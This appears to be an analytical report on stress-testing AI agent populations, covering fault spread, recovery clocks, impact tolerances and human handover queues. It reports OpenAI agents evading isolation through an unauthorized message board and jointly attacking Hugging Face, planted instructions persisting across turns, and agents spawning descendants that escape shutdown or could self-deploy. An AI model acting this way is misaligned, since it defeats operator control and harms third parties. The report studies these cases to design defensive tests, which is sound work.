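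Checks between the stages completely stopped the planted fault from spreading. But they compared each output with a reference that Wang had generated before planting the fault, and companies seldom already have a correct answer for new work. Wang calls the result an upper bound on what such checks can achieve.

Other chains reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains built from three different models and scored the unsupported claims in each answer from 0 to 1. In chains of three agents, the average score fell 36%, from 0.422 to 0.272. The later agents also removed some correct material, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

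The two experiments measured different things, but the type of fault may explain much of the contrast. Jamshidi and colleagues studied factual errors that the models made on their own, and an agent can compare a factual claim with what it already knows. It has no similar way to check a planted instruction to always recommend a certain product. In a separate experiment by Wang, one model corrected strongly implausible false facts every time but still followed planted preferences and instructions in every trial ten turns later. Some other models kept repeating the false facts. A stress test that used only factual errors could therefore make a population look better at containing failures than it is, so the scenario should include faults that the agents cannot easily check.

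### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The best public account of how many agents took part comes from an investigation led by METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives these counts:

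- OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other.
- More than 50 found an unauthorized shared message board within a few hours of its first message.
- About 1,200 used the board over the following days.
- About 700 of those joined the attack.

The share of agents affected depends heavily on the denominator. The 700 attackers were about 58% of the agents on the board, but at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI had launched. A more useful estimate of adoption comes from the 533 agents that METR identified as having been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined, although some may have taken part only briefly. The 58% is lower partly because it includes agents whose runs had ended before the attack began.

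These agents were not a random sample. Those that looked for a way around the rules had usually received tasks that an unintended flaw in the evaluation made impossible. About 95% of the attackers were also copies of a single research model, so some of the apparent spread may be a tendency they shared from the start. METR's counts are also approximate, because its staff relied on AI agents to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts and estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity.

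A shared board makes it impossible to calculate a reliable branching ratio, because one post could reach hundreds of readers and an agent that adopted the behavior after reading 50 posts has no single source. The board also changes the number of contacts each agent has. If 1,200 agents all read each other's posts, each has 1,199 contacts, and even a 0.1% chance of adoption per contact gives a ratio of about 1.2. The ratio is lower in practice because agents read only some of the posts, but it can still grow as more agents join the board.

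For stress testing, the most important fact may be that the agents were not supposed to have any contact with each other. A tester who multiplied the number of permitted connections by the chance of adoption would have predicted no spread. Testers should therefore release a fault and observe where it spreads, using a map of permitted connections only to choose where to release it.

### A hurdle for spread

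A usable hurdle could read as follows. *Start a fault in one randomly chosen agent, let it run until it stops, and repeat this 300 times, each time on a fresh copy of the population under stress. The population passes if the 300 runs affect no more than 600 agents in total, counting the starting agents, and if no more than one run affects over 20 agents or reaches over three firms.*

The limit of 600 affected agents across 300 runs allows an average outbreak of 2 agents, which corresponds to a branching ratio of 0.5. The tester counts affected agents without having to trace which agent affected which, so the rule would still work if failures spread through something like a shared message board. A population whose true ratio is 0.45 would nearly always meet this limit, while one at 0.55 would meet it about one time in 20. The separate limit on large outbreaks is there because an average can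 hide a few of them. At a ratio of 0.8, about 14 of the 300 runs would exceed 20 agents. The figures 0.5, 20 and three are illustrative, and a regulator might want stricter ones for agents that can move money or control equipment.

On the Hugging Face figures, the number of affected agents could be the 1,200 that used the board or the 700 that joined the attack. The stricter count is better for measuring harm, but it misses agents that pass a fault on without acting on it. A workable definition of an affected agent is one that takes an action or sends an output that it would not have without the fault. Testers can identify these agents by running the same tasks without the fault and comparing the results. Agents that later correct themselves should still count, because they may already have passed the fault on.

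Even with a clear definition, automatic counting can go wrong. Wang compared a simple keyword search with a model acting as judge. In the tests with false facts, the search wrongly flagged 83% of the answers that the judge rated clean. For example, an agent that gave the capital of France as Paris, not Lyon, counted as contaminated because its answer contained the word "Lyon". A population that is good at correcting errors explicitly could therefore fail the test.

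A count of affected agents should include every agent that the fault reaches, whichever firm runs it. If a bank counts only its own agents, a failure can look contained while those agents pass faults to 40 suppliers. The count of affected firms should also include companies whose systems the agents act on. Every attacker in the Hugging Face incident was an OpenAI agent, so a count of only the firms that ran affected agents would have been one and would have left out Hugging Face.

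Whether anyone can make such a count depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. When one organization governs every agent, it can run the whole test itself. When several organizations share a platform under agreed rules, the operator can run the test only if the rules let it plant faults in members' agents and see the results. The open internet has no central authority. A firm there can test its own agents against simulated outsiders, but the result will depend on how realistic the simulation is.

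Starting from a random agent is another limit, because an attacker would choose a well-connected one. The tester should therefore also report separate runs that start from the busiest agents. A shared fault can also start in many agents at once. At a ratio of 0.5, a bad update that hits 1,000 agents directly would affect about 2,000 in total, even though the population meets this pass mark.

The quickest way to pass is to cut links between agents, but agents also use those links to correct each other. Niu and colleagues calculated this trade-off for 32 agents that each give the right answer 65% of the time and take a majority vote with their contacts. An agent needs at least 16 contacts to be right 90% of the time. In one of their examples, each contact adds 0.04 to the branching ratio, so 16 contacts give 0.64. A pass mark of 1 would permit this network, and even one with 24 contacts per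 agent, where accuracy is about 94%. A pass mark of 0.5 permits only 12 contacts per agent, which lowers accuracy to about 87%.

This calculation assumes that the agents make independent mistakes. Agents that share a model often make the same ones, so extra contacts would improve accuracy less, and cutting links would reduce it less. Cutting links might also do little to limit the spread. If an agent sends the same number of messages to fewer contacts, each remaining contact becomes more likely to adopt the fault. Niu and colleagues show that the branching ratio then stays the same however many links the operator removes.

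An operator can instead reduce the chance of adoption, for example by checking work when it passes between agents, or by ensuring that agents can tell their owner's instructions from text sent by other agents. To meet the hurdle of 0.5, the chance of adoption can be at most 10% with five contacts, or 25% with two. The tester should also report how many ordinary tasks the population completes correctly before and after any changes the operator makes to pass, to help show whether it passed by improving its checks or by isolating its agents.

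## How long recovery takes

A faster response gives a fault less time to spread, so a stress test should time the response as well as count the affected agents. Payment systems, stock exchanges and banks already have time limits for recovering from disruption that testers can borrow from.

### Four clocks

"Recovery time" can refer to at least four different periods. Suppose a firm's agents pay 20 supplier invoices a minute. At 10:00 a faulty update makes them start sending 30% of payments to the wrong accounts.

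| Clock | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | First wrong payment, 10:00 | The firm notices the fault, 10:30 | 30 minutes |
| Stopping | The firm notices the fault, 10:30 | The last faulty agent stops paying, 10:40 | 10 minutes |
| Restoration | The last faulty agent stops paying, 10:40 | The agents are back at full capacity, 13:00 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Repair | The last faulty agent stops paying, 10:40 | The firm recovers the last payment it can | 3 days |

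The number of wrong payments depends only on how long detection and stopping take. In those 40 minutes the agents make 800 payments and send 240 of them to the wrong accounts. A faster restart would not have prevented any of these errors. Restoration determines how long suppliers wait for their money. Repair can continue long after the service returns, and may never be complete. If the firm recovers 210 payments but the other 30 recipients have disappeared with the money, the tester should report the 30 lost payments alongside the three days.

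The tester knows exactly when the planted fault began, but detection is still hard to test fairly because staff who expect a test watch more closely than usual. In ordinary operation, detection can take far longer than 30 minutes. Anthropic, for example, took two months to detect and report a false tip that one of its models sent to a police website in July 2026. To get a more realistic time, the tester can agree with the firm on a window of several weeks and not tell the staff on duty when the fault will start.

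### The resilience curve

A resilience curve plots the level of a service against time. It drops when the disruption begins and climbs back as the service recovers. The area between the normal level and the curve is the service lost:

lost service = ∫ (N − Q(t)) dt,

where N is the normal level and Q(t) is the actual level at time t. When the level is constant for a while, the area is just the shortfall multiplied by its duration. Suppose that the firm in the example restarts half its agents at 12:00 and the rest at 13:00.

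| Period | Correct payments, as a share of normal | Correct payments lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:40 | 70% | 30% × 40 minutes × 20 = 240 |
| 10:40–12:00 | 0% | 100% × 80 minutes × 20 = 1,600 |
| 12:00–13:00 | 50% | 50% × 60 minutes × 20 = 600 |
| Total | | 2,440 |

The loss equals 122 minutes of normal service. A dashboard that counted every payment sent would show full service until 10:40, including the period when the agents did all the damage. The curve for agents should therefore count only correct work.

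The curve also shows why a single duration can mislead. This incident lasts 80 minutes from the halt to the first restart, but three hours from the first wrong payment to full service, so whether it passes a two-hour limit depends on the definition. The area avoids that problem but doesn't show the shape of the disruption, so a tester needs both the duration and the area. For example, a complete outage for two hours loses as much service as a 10% shortfall for 20 hours, which many customers would hardly notice.

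### Impact tolerances

The closest existing pass mark for recovery is the UK's impact tolerance, the most disruption a service may suffer before the damage becomes intolerable. The Bank of England supervises banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority, whose *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021) explains how these firms must set an impact tolerance for each important service they provide to people outside the firm.

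The firm assumes that the service has failed, regardless of cause or probability. It then considers longer and longer outages until one would endanger the firm, an insurer's policyholders or, for firms that meet certain criteria, UK financial stability. If financial stability would be at risk after five days, the tolerance must fall within five days. The tolerance must hold at the busiest times as well as in normal conditions, and the board must approve it.

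Every tolerance must include a time limit, and a firm can add an amount. For example, it might decide that a service must not run below 60% of normal capacity for more than four hours. The invoice agents were below 60% for 2 hours 20 minutes, so they would meet that tolerance.

A firm remains within a tolerance if it can keep disruption below the limit in severe but plausible scenarios. The rules took effect on 31 March 2022, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to reach that standard, which they must now maintain. The standard applies even when a supplier fails, so a bank whose agents stop because an AI provider is down must still meet its tolerance. The Prudential Regulation Authority does not expect firms to stay within the limit in every scenario, and it wants them to test some in which they expect to exceed it, such as a loss of power or telecommunications. The board then judges whether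 that failure is acceptable and explains its reasoning to supervisors.

An impact tolerance is a looser standard than a capital ratio because each firm sets its own, so two banks with identical outages could get different results. The tolerance also applies to each disruption separately, however often disruptions happen. Agents that failed completely for three hours every week would still stay within the four-hour tolerance.

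The Prudential Regulation Authority treats a service that continues without sufficient integrity as outside its tolerance, a rule that suits agents particularly well. Under this rule, the disruption to the invoice service began with the wrong payments at 10:00, even though the agents were still running at full speed.

### Two hours and the end of the day

Stricter limits apply to financial market infrastructures, the payment systems, clearing houses and securities depositories through which other firms settle what they owe. Under guidance from international committees of central banks (CPMI) and securities regulators (IOSCO), quoted by the Association of Corporate Treasurers, they should design and test their systems to safely resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption. They should also be able to complete settlement by the end of the same day.

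EU law requires central securities depositories, which record who owns shares and bonds, to set recovery objectives of no more than two hours for critical functions (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). Trading venues must be able to resume "within or close to 2 hours".

A payment system can meet one deadline and miss the other. One that restarts after 90 minutes with a huge backlog may still miss the end-of-day deadline, while one that is down for five hours may clear everything by closing time. The end of the day matters more for many payments because the debt is due then. The Prudential Regulation Authority also gives the end of the day as an example of how a firm could state a tolerance. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* suggests other possible measures for companies that run payment systems, including the number of users affected and the volume and value of disrupted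 payments.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, revised its own impact tolerance for payments and settlement in March 2023, after a test in which corrupted data disrupted a retail payments scheme. According to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the test showed the importance of reducing the impact on customers, for example by giving them credit, as well as finding another way to deliver the payment. If a bank lends a family money while their wages are delayed, the harm is smaller even though restoration takes just as long.

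### How the Bank of England tests recovery

The 2022 payments exercise was part of the series of tests the Bank now calls CORST. Firms take part voluntarily. In the 2024 test they modeled the effects of hypothetical disruptions to wholesale financial services, supplied data and attended workshops on how they would respond. The Bank calls the tests exploratory and publishes themes from the results. Its description of them includes no pass mark. The committee used the 2022 results to revise the tolerance, rather than judging the results against a preset threshold as in a bank capital test.

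The 2026 test covers the failure of a cloud provider, a fault shared by the many firms that rent computing from it. The Bank expects to publish the findings in summer 2027. The 2027 test will include a scenario involving frontier AI (the most capable models), according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It will examine how individual firms and the wider sector respond to incidents and restore services. The Bank also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how financial authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous AI-related incidents.

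The Bank of England has committed to this exercise, whereas AI turmoil is only one option for the system-wide market exercise. It may still reveal little about agent populations, because its announced focus is on cyber incidents and the disruption they cause. A bank could recover well from an AI-assisted attack without learning how to stop its own agents. The Bank of England does acknowledge in its November 2026 stability report that recent incidents have illustrated the difficulty of controlling both individual agents and groups of them.

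Banks' confidence is weak evidence that they can recover. KPMG (2026) surveyed 150 UK banking executives, and 93% believed they could maintain business continuity in a large-scale AI disruption. Yet 26% had never run a scenario test for the failure of AI systems, and another 47% had run only one.

### Market-wide halts and stand-in banks

In her June speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised two ideas that would work across firms, presenting both as questions to explore rather than policy. The first was a kind of kill switch for the whole market, which could slow or halt trading during a meltdown that malfunctioning AI had set off. The second was a system that would let one institution take over another's basic functions during a disruption. She gave Ukraine's "Power Banking" program, launched in 2022, as an example.

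A market-wide halt could greatly shorten the stopping time, because the authorities would not have to wait for each firm to work out whether its own agents were at fault. It would also cause an outage for firms whose agents were working properly, and would catch some of those agents halfway through a transaction. For example, an agent that had bought shares but not yet sold the contract meant to offset the risk would leave its owner exposed until trading resumed.

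A test of a kill switch should measure the time until the last affected action, not until someone presses the button, because agents may already have sent instructions that brokers or other agents will carry out after the halt. The tester should also include false alarms, since operators who hesitate to use the switch will be slow in a real emergency. The Bank's 2024 test showed that firms needed to understand disconnection better so that they could decide which links to market infrastructure to keep during an incident.

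A substitute bank would reduce the depth of the disruption. If one had handled 30% of the invoice payments during the 80-minute halt, the firm would have lost 1,120 payments in that period instead of 1,600. But a substitute could have the same fault, for example if its agents depend on the same AI model, and even a healthy bank might not have the capacity to do another bank's work in addition to its own.

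Breeden also asked whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild core systems from "bare metal", which means reinstalling everything on empty machines. The Bank of England raised similar options in its July 2026 stability report. It questioned whether current recovery standards are still adequate if frontier AI leaves firms less time to identify, contain and recover from cyber incidents.

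### Two hours at machine speed

Regulators set the existing time limits for systems whose main failure is that they stop. Faulty agents may keep acting, and the harm then grows with the number of actions they take:

harm = actions per hour × share that are harmful × harm per action × hours until stopped.

The table compares a team of clerks with a population of agents that does a thousand times as much work. It assumes that 5% of payments go wrong, that each wrong payment costs $1,000, and that the fault runs for two hours before anyone stops it.

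| | Clerks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Payments per hour | 120 | 120,000 |
| Wrong payments in two hours | 12 | 12,000 |
| Loss in two hours | $12,000 | $12 million |
| Time taken to lose $12,000 | 2 hours | 7.2 seconds |

Both groups would meet a two-hour limit on stopping. To limit the agents' loss to what the clerks could cause, the firm would have to detect the fault and stop every agent within 7.2 seconds, which is too little time for a human to make the decision. Breeden similarly considers it unrealistic to rely on a human to check every agent action during normal operation.

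The difference in this example comes from volume, not speed. If only 120 invoices arrive each hour, fast agents can't pay more than clerks can. Speed matters most where agents can create more work for themselves, as in trading, or where a fault makes them repeat the same action. A tester should therefore measure how many actions the agents take under stress instead of assuming their usual rate.

Dividing any limit on harm by the harm per hour gives a time limit. At $6 million an hour, a limit of $500,000 allows five minutes for detection and stopping combined. This time limit gets shorter as the population grows, whereas a fixed two-hour limit permits more harm with every agent added.

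### Restarts that bring the fault back

Restarting an ordinary program often clears a temporary fault, but a restarted agent may reload the cause from its saved notes, its instructions or the messages waiting from other agents. Financial infrastructures face the same problem with corrupted data. *Cyber Threats and Data Recovery Challenges for FMIs*, published by the clearing house LCH, warns that ordinary methods of copying data can spread the corruption to the backups.

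A firm can restore its agents from a copy saved before the fault, but it has to know when the fault began. If a false supplier record entered the agents' shared memory three weeks ago and the firm keeps copies for only two weeks, it has no clean version to restore. Slow detection therefore allows more harm and makes restoration harder. In Wang's experiments, some models still followed planted preferences ten turns later, so further conversation may not remove the contamination.

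Cleaning most of the population may not prevent another large outbreak. At a branching ratio of 1.2, one affected agent has about a 31% chance of starting one. If an operator cleans every agent except three, and each of the three could start an outbreak independently, the chance of another large outbreak is about 68%. At a ratio of 0.5, another is very unlikely, so a population that contains faults well is also easier to restart.

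A fix can itself cause a disruption. Breeden cites the faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike as a case in which a software fix led to an outage. An operator who rushes a corrected prompt or model to every agent at once takes a similar risk. Restarting the agents in small groups is slower but limits the damage if the correction is wrong.

Some agents may also survive the shutdown. An agent can start others to handle parts of a task, and these may continue on another firm's platform after the original agent stops. Reid and colleagues list more worrying possibilities, including agent populations that replicate and human oversight that becomes overloaded before anyone can intervene. According to the Bank of England's July report, METR found that in May 2026 leading AI companies' internal agents plausibly had the means to deploy themselves without authorization, but could not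 do so robustly. The Bank warned against assuming that such limitations would last.

Testers should measure stopping time up to the point when the last descendant of an affected agent stops. To find these descendants, a tester can give every agent a traceable identity and, after the shutdown, check for activity under any of the population's credentials. An operator's list of running agents is not sufficient, because it may omit the agents that escaped control.

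### When faster is worse

A strict time limit gives firms a reason to restart before they have fixed the problem. Suppose the invoice firm can restart after one hour with a 40% chance that the fault returns, or after three hours with a 2% chance. If the fault returned, it would send another 240 payments to the wrong accounts at a cost of $1,000 each, or $240,000 in total. Waiting two more hours would delay 2,400 invoices at a cost of $10 each, or $24,000 in total.

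- Early restart: 40% × $240,000 = $96,000
- Later restart: $24,000 + 2% × $240,000 = $28,800

The later restart has less than a third of the expected cost, but only the early one meets a two-hour limit.

The Prudential Regulation Authority says that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it when a firm cannot trust the underlying data, and that a tolerance should not force a firm into inappropriate action. According to the National Law Review, market infrastructures following the international guidance should weigh the importance of settling by the end of the day against the risk of spreading an attack. Protiviti's *Principles for Data Recovery From a Severe Cyber Scenario* goes further and prefers a safe but rapid recovery to a mandated recovery time that may harm the institution.

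Judgment of this kind is sensible in a real incident, but it makes a time limit hard to enforce, because any firm that misses the limit can say it was being careful. A tester could ask each firm to list in advance the checks it would complete before restarting, and then see whether it spent the extra time on them. The tester could also count the service as restored only after the agents had worked correctly for a set period, such as 24 hours. If the fault returned within that period, the clock would continue from the original failure, so a firm would gain nothing from a restart that soon failed.

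Recovery time doesn't measure the harm from an irreversible act. Agents that publish a confidential database in the first second and stop in the fifth would score well on stopping time, even though the disclosure can't be undone. The tester has to count such acts separately, under a hard limit. Sometimes an operator can make an act reversible for a while by delaying its effect. If the invoice firm had held every payment for 45 minutes, it could have canceled all 240 wrong ones when it stopped the agents at 10:40. Suppliers would be paid 45 minutes later, which matters little for most invoices.

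Finally, a tester should record who restored the service. If employees pay the invoices by hand while the agents remain switched off, the resilience curve can return to normal before the agents have recovered. The curve also won't show the backlog of other work those employees put off.

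## How much work falls back to humans

The fallback share is the fraction of tasks that agents hand to humans. A customer-service agent may hand over a refund dispute that it can't settle, and a payments agent may ask someone to approve a large transfer. A tester can measure the share in normal times and again during a shock. A rise can mean that safeguards are working, as when agents receive corrupted prices and stop to ask a human, or that the agents have failed, as when they hand over everything because their model is offline. A low share may mean that agents need little help or that they aren't asking when they should.

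### Missed and unnecessary handovers

Suppose a tester gives three agent populations the same 10,000 tasks, including 300 designed so that an agent should ask for help.

| | Population A | Population B | Population C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks handed over | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Fallback share | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Necessary handovers | 290 | 100 | 95 |
| Unnecessary handovers | 210 | 400 | 5 |
| Missed handovers | 10 | 200 | 205 |

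A and B hand the same share of work to humans, but B's agents went ahead alone on 200 tasks that needed a human. C would rank first if the goal were to hand over as little as possible, but it has the most missed handovers. A tester can count missed handovers only by planting tasks for which the right decision is known.

Agents that choose well which tasks to hand to humans save a lot of human work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2% of its tasks and the other 29.6%. For a population that handles 100,000 tasks an hour, that gap would mean 9,600 extra reviews an hour.

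The fallback share can also drop because users tire of approval prompts and turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Automatic approval brings the share close to zero without making the agent safer. The share is therefore meaningful only alongside measures of how much work the available staff can handle and how well they review it.

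### Handover rates in deployed agents

Published rates vary widely, partly because firms count different things. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of Airbnb's support assistant, which the company tested on 1,346 users in March 2026. The share of replies that offered to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% with the old version to 2.49% with the new one, but the rate of actual handovers fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. A tester who counted offers would have reported a 74% drop in fallback, although the staff had almost as much work as before.

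Airbnb also guards against missed handovers. Separate models detect safety-sensitive messages and send them to humans regardless of the assistant's decision, and a follow-up program reviews flagged conversations.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. In August 2024 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran an experiment in which customer-service workers supervised an AI agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, found that workers took over in 65% of the agent's 11,069 chats. Monitoring software triggered most of these handovers, usually because the problem was beyond the agent's abilities, while workers stepped in unprompted in 12% of the agent's chats. However, Alibaba gave the agent only standard problems, which made up less than 10% of all chats, so humans handled more than 96% of the total. Agents have improved greatly since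 2024, so neither figure is a benchmark for today's systems.

### The queue

An agent population might handle 100,000 tasks an hour and hand 1% of them to human staff, who can clear 1,500 an hour. Staff receive 1,000 tasks an hour, so no queue forms. If a shock raises the share to 5% for four hours, staff receive 5,000 tasks an hour and the queue grows by 3,500 an hour, reaching 14,000 tasks.

After the shock, the usual 1,000 tasks an hour still take up most of the staff's time. They have room for only 500 tasks an hour from the backlog, which therefore takes 28 hours to clear. The calculation for each hour is

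queue = max(0, previous queue + new handovers − staff capacity).

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) uses the same formula to simulate coding agents' requests for help. In its model, agents ask for help more often as unresolved flaws build up in the code, so neglected problems create more work for staff.

Staff at the firm in the example could handle 50% more work than they normally get. A rise from 1% to 1.5% in the share of work that falls back to them would use all of that spare capacity. If the agent population doubled and the firm hired nobody, even the normal 1% would exceed the staff's capacity and the queue would never clear.

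Surges in handovers are hard to predict from records of normal operation because handovers are not independent. If each task had an independent 1% chance of a handover, the hourly total would almost never exceed 1,100. The agent described in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) hands over a conversation when it can't retrieve the data it needs, among other reasons, so a customer database outage could cause thousands of handovers at once. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) also warns that agents built on similar models can be vulnerable to the same inputs.

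### A hurdle based on surge capacity

Surge capacity is the number of tasks an hour that staff can handle during a shock, including anyone the firm can call in from other work. Dividing peak handovers by it gives a surge ratio:

surge ratio = peak handovers per hour ÷ surge capacity per hour.

Without extra staff, the ratio in the example is 5,000 ÷ 1,500, or 3.3. Any ratio above 1 means that a queue will form, and the length of the shock determines how long tasks wait. If staff always take the oldest task first and work at a constant rate, the last task to arrive during the shock waits longest:

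longest wait = length of shock × (surge ratio − 1).

| Surge capacity per hour | Surge ratio | Tasks waiting when the shock ends | Longest wait | Time to clear the queue after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 3.3 | 14,000 | 9 hours 20 minutes | 28 hours |
| 2,500 | 2.0 | 10,000 | 4 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 4,000 | 1.25 | 4,000 | 1 hour | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 0 | None | None |

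The first 1,000 tasks of extra capacity cut the clearing time by more than three quarters, because they triple the capacity left over for the backlog.

A hurdle of 1 would rule out any queue, but the firm would need more than three times its usual capacity to handle a rare event. That may be justified when a delay is dangerous. For other work, the firm can derive the hurdle from its impact tolerance. If tasks can wait up to two hours, the firm can accept a ratio of 1.5 during a four-hour shock, so it needs capacity for about 3,300 tasks an hour.

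The tester should also track the age of the oldest waiting task, which shows whether the tolerance was met, and keep measuring until the queue clears. With a capacity of 1,500, the oldest task is 2 hours 48 minutes old when the shock ends. The age doesn't peak until more than nine hours later, when it reaches 9 hours 20 minutes.

A firm can also stay within the limit without adding people. It can put urgent tasks first. If a fifth of the 5,000 hourly handovers are urgent, the usual staff can deal with those 1,000 immediately, and only the others wait. It can also slow the agents down, as Reid and colleagues (2026) recommend when the load exceeds what reviewers can handle. If agents hand over 5% of their tasks, staff who can clear 1,500 handovers an hour can support a population that handles 30,000 tasks an hour. The other 70,000 tasks don't get done, and the tester should count them as lost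 service.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused a surge in requests for human confirmation from Waymo's robotaxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation before they proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the outage affected nearly a third of the city, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The surge created a backlog, and some replies arrived late, which added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. Waymo paused its service in the area, directed cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves.

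Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its account doesn't include the number of requests, the number of people answering them or the waiting times, so outsiders can't calculate a surge ratio from it. The company's main remedy is to give the cars information about regional outages so that they proceed more decisively. If this reduces requests, it lowers the peak without adding staff. A tester would then have to check that the cars still request confirmation when they should.

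The case also shows two problems that the queue formula leaves out. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks too. Remote staff can't help a car that can't reach them, so a tester should measure surge capacity under the same shock that causes the handovers. According to Stanford CIS, a technology-law research center, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who answered the oldest request first might have tried to free a car that was still blocked by another.

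In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should respond to the outage by requiring some proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake. A stress test with a limit on waiting time could supply part of that proof.

### How well people review under load

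Staff could clear any queue in minutes by approving everything in it. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers come to do this less deliberately, as they start to trust automated results and stop forming their own view, and as repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex. This can go unnoticed for a long time before a serious error gets through.

Some of the best evidence comes from software projects. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell 22% between the first and last tenths, which suggests that people were checking less. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog rather than more careful reading.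 The higher approval rate may still have been justified if the agents' code had improved, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality.

An experiment can avoid that problem by planting the errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is little use as a test result. Time was a better guide, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't.

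A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. The two studies suggest that detection may be low even without a queue, but neither varied the reviewers' workload, so they don't show how far detection falls as a queue grows.

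The condition of a task at handover matters too. In the Alibaba experiment, when workers took over because of a technical problem, customers were about as satisfied as those served by a human throughout. When software triggered the handover because the customer was frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale, and workers sent fewer messages than in other handovers. The chats were 41% longer than comparable human ones, though that includes the time before the worker took over. If the handovers in the queue example took staff 40% longer during the shock, the backlog would take 44 hours to clear instead of 28.

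Reid and colleagues suggest measuring review quality directly by planting known errors among the tasks that reviewers receive. The tester compares the share of errors that reviewers catch with ample time to the share they catch under a realistic workload. Suppose they catch 90% with ample time and 40% under load, and that 5% of the 20,000 handovers during the shock contain a serious error. Reviewers would miss 100 of these 1,000 errors with ample time and 600 under load. A pass should therefore depend on detection under load and on missed handovers as well as on the queue, since an operator could otherwise shorten the queue by rushing reviews or by handing over fewer of the cases that need a human.

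### Lost skill

Surge capacity can shrink even if the number of staff stays the same. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. She called this an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents and concludes that today's agents weaken the abilities that oversight depends on.

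In the coding experiment, seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and six beginners fixed 17%. With groups this small, the result is only limited evidence that programming skill helps people fix such defects. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. If that holds more widely, supervising agents won't by itself make people better reviewers.

A firm that automated its invoice processing three years ago may still list the old team's output as its backup capacity. The tester should instead time the current staff, and any recruits the firm would call in, as they process invoices without agents.

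Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people to keep their skills in use. In the queue example, the firm could give staff 500 ordinary tasks an hour for practice, which would fill their spare time. During a surge, staff could return those tasks to the agents if the agents could still do them. This practice work raises the fallback share in normal times, so the tester should report it separately from the tasks that agents chose to hand over.

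Alibaba's workers had a similar mix of tasks, supervising the agent while handling other customers themselves. Ratings for the chats they handled alone rose by 0.09 points. Wang and colleagues think workers who only supervise might step in sooner, but could gradually lose their knowledge of customers' problems.

### How much autonomy UK financial firms allow

In much of finance, humans still make most of the decisions. The evidence comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority and published in October. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports these results from the 105 firms that completed the full survey:

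- 80% used agents to support human decisions.
- 46% had agents that could carry out actions within preset rules.
- 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

A firm can appear in several of these groups. The survey counts firms, not tasks, so it doesn't give a fallback share. Where an agent only advises, a person decides every case, so the fallback share is close to 100% by design. The useful test for those firms is to switch the agent off and measure how many cases the staff can decide without it.

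A surge in handovers is a greater risk for agents that normally finish the work themselves. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive activities, such as executing trades or starting payments, within the next year. Surges are more likely to come from customer communication, which 16% of firms had partly automated with agents, or 34% including planned deployments. Only around half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring of their AI, so some may not know how often their agents ask for help.

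### Several firms, one reserve
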